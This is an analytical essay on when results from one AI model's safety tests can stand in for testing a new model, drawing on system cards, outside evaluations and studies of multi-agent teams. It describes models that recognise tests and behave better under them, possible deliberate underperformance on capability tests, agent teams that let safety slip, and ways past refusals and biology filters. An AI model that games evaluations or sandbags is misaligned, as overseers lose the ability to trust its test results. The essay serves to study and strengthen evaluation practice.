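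Kaplan also warns that the trend is harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If larger models are better at recognising tests, some of their advantage may come from behaving well because they know they are being tested.

### How test recognition weakens both results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the model mentioned tests less but was better at identifying them when asked. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw the model say it was being tested so often that Apollo could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognized tests much more than before,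 with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. OpenAI's Pachocki expects the problem to grow, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Let *b* be how often a model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then

measured rate = b × (1 − r)

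Suppose two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. The reference model otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time and recognises half its tests, so testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. The candidate otherwise misbehaves 2% of the time but recognises 80% of its tests, so testers will measure 0.4%. The candidate will look slightly safer than the reference although its true rate is twice as high.

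If both models recognise half their tests as tests, the comparison between them is still accurate. But testers would underestimate the reference's rate of unsafe behaviour by half, and may have accepted the reference because of that figure. Indirect evidence works only if the reference is acceptable and the candidate is no worse, so it can fail even when the comparison is accurate.

A severe test can also become much weaker if models recognise it. The hypothetical severe test described earlier let only 5% of dangerous models pass. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then always passes, its chance of passing rises to 52.5%. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to only 6%, instead of 0.6%, so the test is hardly better than the light one. A second pass by a sibling model adds little evidence, because both models may have noticed the same clue.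 Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, quoted by thezvi, thinks models recognise tests because the tests share language and components that are easy to spot.

Researchers can partly check whether a model behaves better because it recognizes a test by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies this recognition and running the test again. When Anthropic did so with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and most other results changed little. The model's behavior in real use may therefore be somewhat worse than the tests suggested. Anthropic also considered a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in real use as well. The method is also limited because it reduced the recognition that the model stated much more than the recognition it left unstated.

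A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could also underperform on purpose, which would undermine the capability comparison. Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit case, but the company conceded that subtle, unspoken underperformance could easily escape this check. thezvi suggests comparing scores on dangerous questions with scores on related harmless ones. If a candidate matches its reference in ordinary molecular biology but falls well behind on the dangerous questions, the developer should find out why before treating the low score as reassuring.

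### Which safeguards carry over

Evidence about safeguards transfers to a new model better than evidence about propensities when the safeguards sit outside the model. A filter that checks only the user's request will treat the same request the same way whichever model is used, so earlier results for that filter still apply if the developer hasn't changed it or its settings. Results for a filter that checks the model's answers need a little more care, because the new model may phrase things differently or write longer answers.

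Safeguards that depend on a model's internal workings have to be tested again on a new model, even one with similar capability. thezvi lists the safeguards around Gemini 4 Argon, which include simple text-matching rules, separate classifier models, monitors that read the written reasoning, and probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The text-matching rules can move to a new model unchanged, but a probe usually can't, because the same pattern of internal activity may mean something else in a model with different weights. Reasoning monitors can keep working only if the new model still writes down what it is doing. Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that they continue to do this.

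Training builds refusals into the model itself. Even if the developer reuses the same examples of good refusals, the candidate may generalise from them differently and be vulnerable to different jailbreaks (requests worded to get around the refusals). Attacks that worked on the reference model are a good first test for the candidate. If they all fail, the developer learns that the old weaknesses are fixed, but some testers still have to look for new ones because attackers will.

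A system can let through more harmful requests even if its filter stays the same, because the new model may refuse fewer of them. Suppose the reference model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of the rest, so 0.5% of all harmful requests get through. If the candidate model refuses only 60%, the same filter lets through 2%, four times as many. Both figures are probably too low, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model is also more likely to get past the filter.

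Sometimes the safeguard includes another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it added classifiers for biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier AI. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers fired on about 5% of ordinary queries, and flagged biology questions went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. An outsider who tested Fable with dangerous biology questions would therefore have mostly measured Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had later replaced the fallback model, those results would no longer have described the product, even if Fable and its classifiers had stayed the same.

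### Tools and longer answers

The product through which people use a model can make the same weights much more capable. For example, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the version in Google's app could run code and search the web. A score from that version is weak evidence of what the model can do without those tools, and testing the model without them could badly understate what the app can do.

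A model's measured capability also depends on the software around it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of low-level computer code, and treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With a new *scaffold* (the software that feeds a model its instructions and tools and manages its attempts), Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, more than double its result in the standard setup. The new scaffold moved the same model from below the 300-fold threshold to well above it. If a developer tests the candidate with the standard scaffold and the reference with the better one, the scaffolds will create a difference in measured capability that is unrelated to the models.

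Computation per answer has a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Google raised the limit on Argon's output from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, so that it could reason for longer on hard problems. More computation can also pay for more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

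1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 2%, a single attempt looks nearly harmless, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. The danger is greatest in tasks where the user can easily tell a success from a failure, such as breaking into a computer. When checking an answer requires a laboratory, it is much harder to find the two right answers among 98 wrong ones.

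If the candidate model will have more tools, time or attempts in the product than the reference model had in its most demanding safety test, the earlier result doesn't cover the product. Developers have tested models in one configuration and sold them in another, so a reviewer needs the test settings as well as the scores.

### Several agents working together

The clearest evidence that a system can behave worse than its model comes from teams of AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving the business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Each agent concentrated on its own part of the job and overlooked the rules that applied to the whole.

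In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of those cases and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

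Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not communicate with each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and setup, and then repeated the exercise with a program that recommends news articles. In that task, the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

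| Model | Team's safety score relative to a single agent, sepsis | Same comparison, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

On the sepsis test, a 59-point gap between the single agent and the team means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. Both used the same model, so comparing models could not have predicted the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on news, so a developer could not have used one task to predict the other, or one Claude model to predict the next.

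Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's sepsis score was on average 24 points higher than a team's, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This explanation worked less well for the news task. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

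Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. This brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level on sepsis, and on news too, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. A few lines of instructions about who is responsible can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and a developer that changes them has changed the system it tested.

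The experiments show that good results for a single agent can't replace a test of the team. They don't show how much worse teams are in general, because they covered only Claude models and earlier work had already found a gap on the software tasks.

### Why related models still tell us something

A developer could fairly object that the candidate and the reference should resemble each other more than two models from different companies do, because the same staff usually trained both, with much of the same data and similar methods.

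In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used only models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned their answers to individual questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. Two models that share a pretrained base and fine-tuning data may therefore turn out much alike, even when the fine-tuning has bad effects.

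The objection is strongest when the two products share their weights, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do and the 5.1 versions did before them. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the 5.2 versions differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has little reason to repeat a capability test that it ran on those weights without safeguards.

Bad results carry over between separately trained models more reliably than good ones, as they do from small training runs. The error that exposed written reasoning during training affected three Claude models, so finding it in one was a good reason to suspect the others. But one change in the candidate's training can be enough to undo a good result. Related models can also share a fault that the developer's usual tests miss, so the reference model's passing those tests does not rule out the fault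 in the candidate.

The resemblance is most useful for deciding where to look for problems. A developer can start with the reference model's known weaknesses, spend less time on areas where nothing has changed, and keep the longer tests for new training methods, tools and permissions. Most of the checks below take a few days or less, so the resources needed for a severe test don't justify skipping them.

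| Evidence from the reference model | Does it carry over? | Cheapest useful check on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of a dangerous ability | Yes, if the candidate is no stronger in that field and has no better tools | Run both models on the same tasks, and compare dangerous scores with related harmless ones |
| Good behaviour | Weakly, even between close relatives | Repeat the automated behaviour tests on the final version, including tasks with a visible grader |
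| A known fault in training or behaviour | Presume that it does | Search the training records for the same error and repeat the test that exposed it |
| Honest written reasoning | No | Set tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and count how many cheats it mentions |
| Results from tests the model may have recognised | No, and the reference's own result is in doubt | Suppress the recognition and rerun a sample, or build tests from real use |
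| An unchanged filter on requests | Yes | Confirm the version and settings |
| An unchanged filter on answers | Mostly | Run it on a sample of the candidate's answers |
| Probes of internal activity | No | Refit them and measure their error rates again |
| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | No | Replay the attacks that worked before, then have testers look for new ones |
| Results with fewer tools or less computation | No | Rerun the hardest tasks with the settings planned for release |
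| Results for a single agent | Not to a team | Run the same few tasks with one agent and with the planned team |

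## Deciding whether the remaining doubt justifies the test

Less demanding checks can reduce doubt about whether a candidate model is dangerous, but they rarely remove it, so the developer still has to decide whether the most demanding test is worth running. Developers who skip the test usually argue that a stronger model has already passed it, that the candidate has changed too little to matter, that they have already designed their safeguards for a bad result, or that equally capable models are available anyway. Any of these can be a good reason, but each depends on different facts.

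### A stronger model has already passed

Every dangerous task requires a minimum level of skill. If the reference model is below that level and the candidate is no better at the task, the candidate is below it too. This reasoning holds only if the severe test brought out the reference model's full ability and the candidate's users don't have better tools or more attempts than the testers had.

The argument is most convincing for a smaller model from the same family that scores clearly lower on every relevant test, even when given more attempts than the larger model. To be more dangerous, the smaller model would have to do the whole task better despite doing each part worse.

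Most failures come from ranking the models by general ability, or by an average within the dangerous field. Suppose a task has three steps, and the user needs the model's help with all of them. The reference succeeds at the first two steps 95% of the time and at the last 10% of the time. The candidate's success rates are 70%, 70% and 50%. The reference has the higher average, 67% against 63%, but it completes the whole task only 9% of the time, while the candidate does so about 25% of the time. The reference's result can replace a test of the candidate only if the candidate is weaker at the step that held the reference back, so the developer needs to know which step that was.

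Any fault in the reference model's assessment also carries over to models that rely on it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but the same argument covered all of these models, so the gap in it affected all of them.

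### The candidate is a small step from a tested model

If the reference model was far below the dangerous level, a slightly better model should be below it too. Like the buffer between gates, that gap has to be large enough to cover the capability gained since the test, the uncertainty in measuring that gain, and any capability that better elicitation could add.

Suppose the tested model scored 20 points below the dangerous level. The uncertainty is 3 points, better elicitation could add 6, and each new release gains 4. These add up to 13 points for the first release after the test, 17 for the second and 21 for the third. The third total exceeds the 20-point margin, so the old test covers only the first two releases.

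The argument is strongest when the margin was measured with a severe test and the developer made a change with well-understood effects, such as compressing the model to run more cheaply. It is weakest when the margin comes from a light test that may have understated the reference model's capabilities. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises OpenAI for treating test results as a lower bound without mentioning a buffer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, mentions "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size.

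The same post argues that a buffer can be better than rushing every test before release. With a wide enough buffer, a developer could release the model and finish the severe test afterwards. Releasing first is reasonable only if the developer can withdraw the model, which rules out models that people can download.

This arithmetic doesn't work for behaviour, because there is no agreed scale for measuring small steps towards misalignment. The post's author doubts that the good behaviour of past models is much evidence about a new one, since a model with the goal of undermining its developers could act on it so rarely that no test would catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly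 with scale. If they do, the behaviour of earlier models is a poor guide to that of the next.

### The developer assumes the worst

A test matters to a developer's decision only if some result would change it. If the developer will apply the stronger safeguards either way, it learns something from the test but doesn't need it to decide. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

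This is the most honest of the four arguments, because the developer doesn't claim to know that the model is harmless. It also often takes little extra work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most releases may need few new ones. But the developer has to use the safeguards that a bad test result would call for, and they have to work on this model.

The assumption also covers only one threshold. In OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical risk, a Tier 2 model can help people with basic training create a known threat, while a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without human help. Assuming that a model has reached Tier 2 doesn't show that it is below Tier 3, and filters that stop novices may not stop a well-funded laboratory.

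Assuming the worst becomes much more disruptive at the top of the scale, because OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for a halt to development. A company that wants to continue has to show that its model is below that threshold. If it assumed the worst at every earlier threshold instead of running the severe tests, it will have few results from them to show how its light tests relate to real danger.

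The safeguards also need testing, including a check that they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the usual blocking. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have recorded suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many had no screening that could stop even the lower of Anthropic's categories of threat actor. A developer that had skipped a biology test because it relied on its filters would have been wrong to assume they covered these users.

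Attackers may get around the filters even when they are on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the system's findings with those of outsiders rewarded for finding such weaknesses between April and September 2026, and declared in October that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them. This is the right kind of evidence because it measures how well the safeguards resist attack. Counting the jailbreaks found in earlier products gives much weaker evidence, because a small skilled team may find one that nobody has reported.

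### The model adds little to what is already available

*Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list possible baselines, including human performance, the world as it was in 2023, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They found that the safety rules of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, allow some comparison with competitors.

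The case for skipping the test is strongest when anyone can already download a model that does everything the candidate can. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so holding back the candidate would protect very few people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends only simplified evaluation for downloadable models well below the frontier. It adds that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm the model could cause later.

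Williams and colleagues argue that a weaker safeguard on one model leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the other dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, more users mean more harm. The case for unchanged risk is weakest for loss of control, because every additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, releasing the second almost doubles the total risk.

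Even when the conditions hold, the argument shows only that the model adds little risk. The total risk may still be very high. How large the added risk appears also depends on how the developer expresses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The definition of a critical model can hide this problem. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet that definition, because the catastrophe could happen with the other.

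### Rules for using marginal risk

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. These conditions are demanding because OpenAI has to find out how capable and how well protected the other developer's model is, which could take more work than testing its own.

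Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally approve its Risk Reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk while the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also explain what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

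The approval rule sends the decision to people with less reason to hurry, but it depends on someone admitting that the argument played a "major role". Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk, even when its own contribution is small, helps with this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the August report's coverage of both absolute risk and the company's contribution to it.

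The European code accepts marginal-risk reasoning most clearly in its security exemption for models "inferior" to a downloadable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. The code compares single versions, so a developer can't use a weak public version to exempt a stronger internal one. But the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at everything, and a specialised biology model could be worse overall but not at biology. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

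### Meta's comparison with its peers

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares Code World Model, a fairly small coding model that anyone can download, with three other downloadable models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model would add no frontier risk beyond what already existed.

| Test | Code World Model | Range of the three peers |
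|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity quiz | 63.6% | 61.4% to 70.5% |
| Hacking challenges solved (of 40) | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% |
| Honesty under pressure, final answers only | 44.8% | 48.4% to 87.3% |

For each dangerous skill in the table, at least one peer matched or beat the model. It wasn't always the same peer, but that doesn't matter for this argument because a misuser can choose the best available model for each task.

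Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges, but Code World Model's true success rate could still be up to about 16 percentage points higher, by the one-sided 95% bound used earlier. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Since both attempted the same challenges, comparing them task by task might give a tighter bound.

Meta also didn't retrain the models to remove refusals or strengthen harmful skills, because it assumed that a misuser would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a serious omission for a downloadable model, because one expert could retrain it and share the result with everyone else. The omission would matter less if retraining improved all four models equally, but Meta didn't test that.

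The honesty scores show how much the choice of peers matters. Meta describes its model as comparable to most of its peers, but gpt-oss-120b scored almost twice as high. Meta's argument also depends on the peers already being available, so it would apply equally if all of them were dangerous.

### Small additions that accumulate

Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year, and every new model raises it by a twentieth of its current level. The first model adds only 0.05 percentage points. After 15 models the chance has doubled, although no developer did anything that looked reckless.

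A developer that compares each model with the best ones already available will see the same small increase in risk every time, even as the total increase since before modern AI grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that people notice the rise and gradually accept it.

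A fixed baseline prevents some of this. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's next one look less capable. The competitor's model can still affect the safeguards OpenAI applies.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable. A commenter replies with the example of three developers that each pose an independent 80% risk of catastrophe. Together they would make catastrophe 99.2% likely, and removing one would lower that only to 96%. The commenter is right that one developer's share can be much smaller than a tenth. But the share in this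 example is small because the other two developers already make catastrophe almost certain, so its small size isn't reassuring.

### What the severe test is worth

The figures in this calculation are invented, except for the threshold for harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a candidate has crossed a dangerous threshold. The light test catches 60% of dangerous models, more than the invented light test earlier, and the severe test catches 95%. Each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and for now we treat their errors as independent.

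Imagine 100,000 such candidates, of which 2,000 are dangerous. The light test catches 1,200 of those and misses 800. It also passes 93,100 of the 98,000 safe models. Of the 93,900 models that pass, 800 are dangerous, or 0.85%. The severe test then catches 760 of the 800, leaving 40 dangerous models among the 88,485 that pass both tests, or about 0.05%.

To put a value on the severe test, let *q* be the chance of danger after the light pass, *s* the share of dangerous models that the severe test catches, *h* the chance that releasing a dangerous model leads to the harm, and *H* the size of the harm. The average loss avoided is

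q × s × h × H

OpenAI counts more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm. If a dangerous model causes $1 billion of damage one time in ten, the test avoids an average loss of

0.0085 × 0.95 × 0.1 × $1 billion ≈ $0.8 million

This calculation assumes that the developer prevents all the harm once it knows about the danger, and doesn't include the value of lives. The laboratory trial described earlier cost $1.9 million. On these figures, a test at that price isn't worth running, even before counting any delay.

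The one-in-ten figure is especially doubtful because it combines several guesses. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend tracing each path from hazard to harm and estimating its likelihood and severity. For example, if there is an 80% chance that someone tries to misuse the model, a 25% chance that they then get past the safeguards and a 50% chance that they then carry out the attack, the chance of harm is 10%. If the safeguards fail 50% of the time instead of 25%, both the chance of harm and the value of the test double.

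The arguments for skipping the test change different parts of the calculation. The starting chance falls below 2% if a stronger model has passed the test, or if the new model is only a small step from one with a wide safety margin. At 0.2%, the test is worth about $80,000. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm reduce the test's value by the same amount, but the developer needs evidence for the 90%. If half the harm would have happened anyway with another available model, the test is worth $0.4 million. A reviewer who cares about absolute risk would also ask what the developer could do about the half that would have happened anyway.

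### When the decision changes

The value of the test depends heavily on the starting chance of danger and the size of the harm.

| Chance of danger before any test | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.2 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| 2% | $0.8 million | $8 million | $81 million |
| 10% | $4.2 million | $42 million | $425 million |

For a test costing $1.9 million, the decision changes when the harm reaches about $2.3 billion, if the starting chance stays at 2%. With a $1 billion harm, it changes when the starting chance reaches about 4.6%. Few developers could know whether that chance is 2% or 5%, so a result this close to the threshold shouldn't determine whether to run the test.

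The size of the harm is just as uncertain. The $1 billion figure is a minimum, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher one, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the harm were $200 billion, the test would be worth about $160 million, more than 80 times the cost of the laboratory trial.

Delay can cost far more than the test. If the severe test holds up a release for four months and each month costs the company $20 million, the total cost rises to about $82 million, and the test is worth its cost only if the harm would exceed $100 billion. Starting the test on a late snapshot of the model would save some of that time. When a company is holding back a release anyway, as Anthropic was in November, testing during the wait adds no delay.

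False alarms also add to the cost. The severe test would flag 4,655 of the 93,100 safe models that passed the light test, along with 760 dangerous ones, so a flagged model would have only a 14% chance of being dangerous. If investigating a false alarm costs $10 million, false alarms add an average of $0.5 million to the cost of each test. The developer should plan for these investigations in advance, because otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss a real warning as another false alarm.

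A developer that counts only its own losses will skip too many tests, because it pays for the test and the delay while most of the damage would fall on other people. If it expects lawsuits and lost customers to cost it $100 million of a $1 billion harm, the test is worth only about $80,000 to the company, although it is worth $800,000 to society as a whole.

A severe test is easier to justify when several models share it. If three releases carry similar risks and a single result applies to all of them, the test avoids about $2.4 million of losses, which is more than its $1.9 million price. This is a good reason to test the most capable model in a family thoroughly and use it as the reference for the rest.

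A company should also consider the total risk of skipping the test at every release. If each release has an independent 0.85% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of 20 is dangerous is about 16%. This doesn't change the average value of each test, but a company or regulator that has set a limit on total risk may find 16% far too high.

### When both tests miss the same models

The calculation so far assumes that the severe test is as likely to catch a dangerous model that passed the light test as any other dangerous model. That would be wrong if some models recognise both tests and hide their abilities. Suppose a certain share of dangerous models pass both tests this way. The light test still catches 60% of all dangerous models, but the severe test catches 95% of only those that don't hide their abilities.

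| Share of dangerous models that fool both tests | Caught by the severe test after a light pass | Average loss avoided | Chance of danger after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | $0.8 million | 0.05% |
| 10% | 71% | $0.6 million | 0.26% |
| 20% | 48% | $0.4 million | 0.47% |
| 40% | 0% | Nothing | 0.90% |

If a fifth of dangerous models can do this, the severe test loses half its value and the doubt that remains after both passes is ten times as large. In the last row, every dangerous model that passes the light test also passes the severe one, so the second pass gives no reassurance. (The chance of danger even rises slightly from 0.85%, because the severe test wrongly removes some safe models.)

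Shared errors make the severe test less worth running and the model less safe to release. The developer needs evidence that would fail for a different reason, such as a test that suppresses the model's ability to recognise testing, or monitoring of its behaviour in real use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, this could weaken both its assessment of the current models and its experience with earlier ones, even though the report presents them as separate reasons for confidence.

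Tests can also share errors without any deception. If three biology quizzes each catch 60% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, passing all three lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 0.15%. If the quizzes contain nearly the same questions, they effectively work as one quiz, and the chance falls only to about 0.85%. Before counting them as three tests, a developer should check on older models whether the quizzes tend to miss the same abilities.

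The easiest mistake is to count one result twice. Suppose a developer puts the chance of danger at 5% before seeing any scores. The candidate passes the light test, which lowers the chance to 2.2%. Someone else then starts from "about 2%", adjusts for the same pass again and gets 0.9%. With the $1 billion harm, the severe test then appears to be worth about $0.9 million instead of $2.1 million, so the developer skips a $1.9 million test that it should have run.

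## Cases in which developers reused earlier results

OpenAI has the longest public record of using one model's results in place of another's. In late 2024 it did this without telling readers. By September 2026 it was naming the tests it skipped, the model whose results it used instead, and its reason for relying on that model, so outsiders can check some of its more recent comparisons.

### o1 and its earlier version

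In the system card OpenAI published when it released o1 in December 2024, o1 scored worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced, on several tests for dangerous abilities. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon said the company had run those tests on an earlier snapshot of o1, which followed instructions less well than the released model. Roon added that the released model was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

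That explanation should worry a safety reviewer. The reference model was a weaker version of the candidate, so its low scores did not establish an upper limit on what the candidate could do. OpenAI would have needed to estimate how much the later training had added and show that o1 would remain below the thresholds after that gain. Instead it presented the scores as o1's. Roon explained this by saying that rapid progress meant the company had to write these reports more often, and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

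In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi objected that certifying a model requires an upper limit on its abilities, while OpenAI's tests gave a lower limit. METR's separate tests suggested that the gap between the two could be large. In those tests, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task, but METR estimated that roughly 70% of its failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and 42 of those failures are spurious. If better software fixed half of the 42, the model's success rate would rise from 40% to 61%.

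OpenAI had rated o1 as a medium risk for persuasion and for weapons of mass destruction, and a low risk for hacking and autonomy. Zvi thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas, but would have been surprised by a high one. The results also didn't cover o1 pro, a more powerful version of the model. Zvi sent OpenAI a draft of his criticism and asked which results applied to the released models, but two days later he had received no substantive answer.

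### The same weights with more computation

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It wasn't the company's strongest model, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch (2025) that its improved performance made a report more important. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran safety tests on the model, relied on another model's results, or did neither.

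The same problem came up two months later with o3-pro, which had no system card. OpenAI referred readers to the card for o3 because both products used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, replied that the reports are called system cards because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar and other launches were coming, it should have said so. Zvi also wanted to see o3-pro's own scores, since more computation had presumably changed them.

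In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had not rerun most of its safety tests on GPT-5-thinking-pro, which was gpt-5-thinking with a setting that makes several attempts at an answer in parallel. OpenAI called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, because parallel attempts can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near OpenAI's High threshold in that area.

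This exception is good practice because a gain too small to matter for a model far below a threshold can push a model near the threshold across it.

The gain is also hard to predict from other tasks, because the same setting helps on some questions and hurts on others. Majority voting is one simple way to combine parallel attempts. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time, but if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right just 16% of the time. Only a test on biology therefore shows the setting's overall effect there. The test also took little extra work, since OpenAI had already built it and only had to run it again with the setting on.

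OpenAI didn't follow up consistently. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and critics pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether Pro was close enough to a threshold to need its own tests, or whether OpenAI had run them privately. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI made the exception a general rule, saying it would test the Pro version separately where the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. That is the right rule, but readers can't check how OpenAI applies it unless the company publishes how near each model is to each threshold.

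### GPT-5.5 Instant

GPT-5.5 Instant is a fast model that does little reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not test the model for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. The argument is that the stronger model had already passed by falling below the High threshold for self-improvement, so the weaker model should fall below it too.

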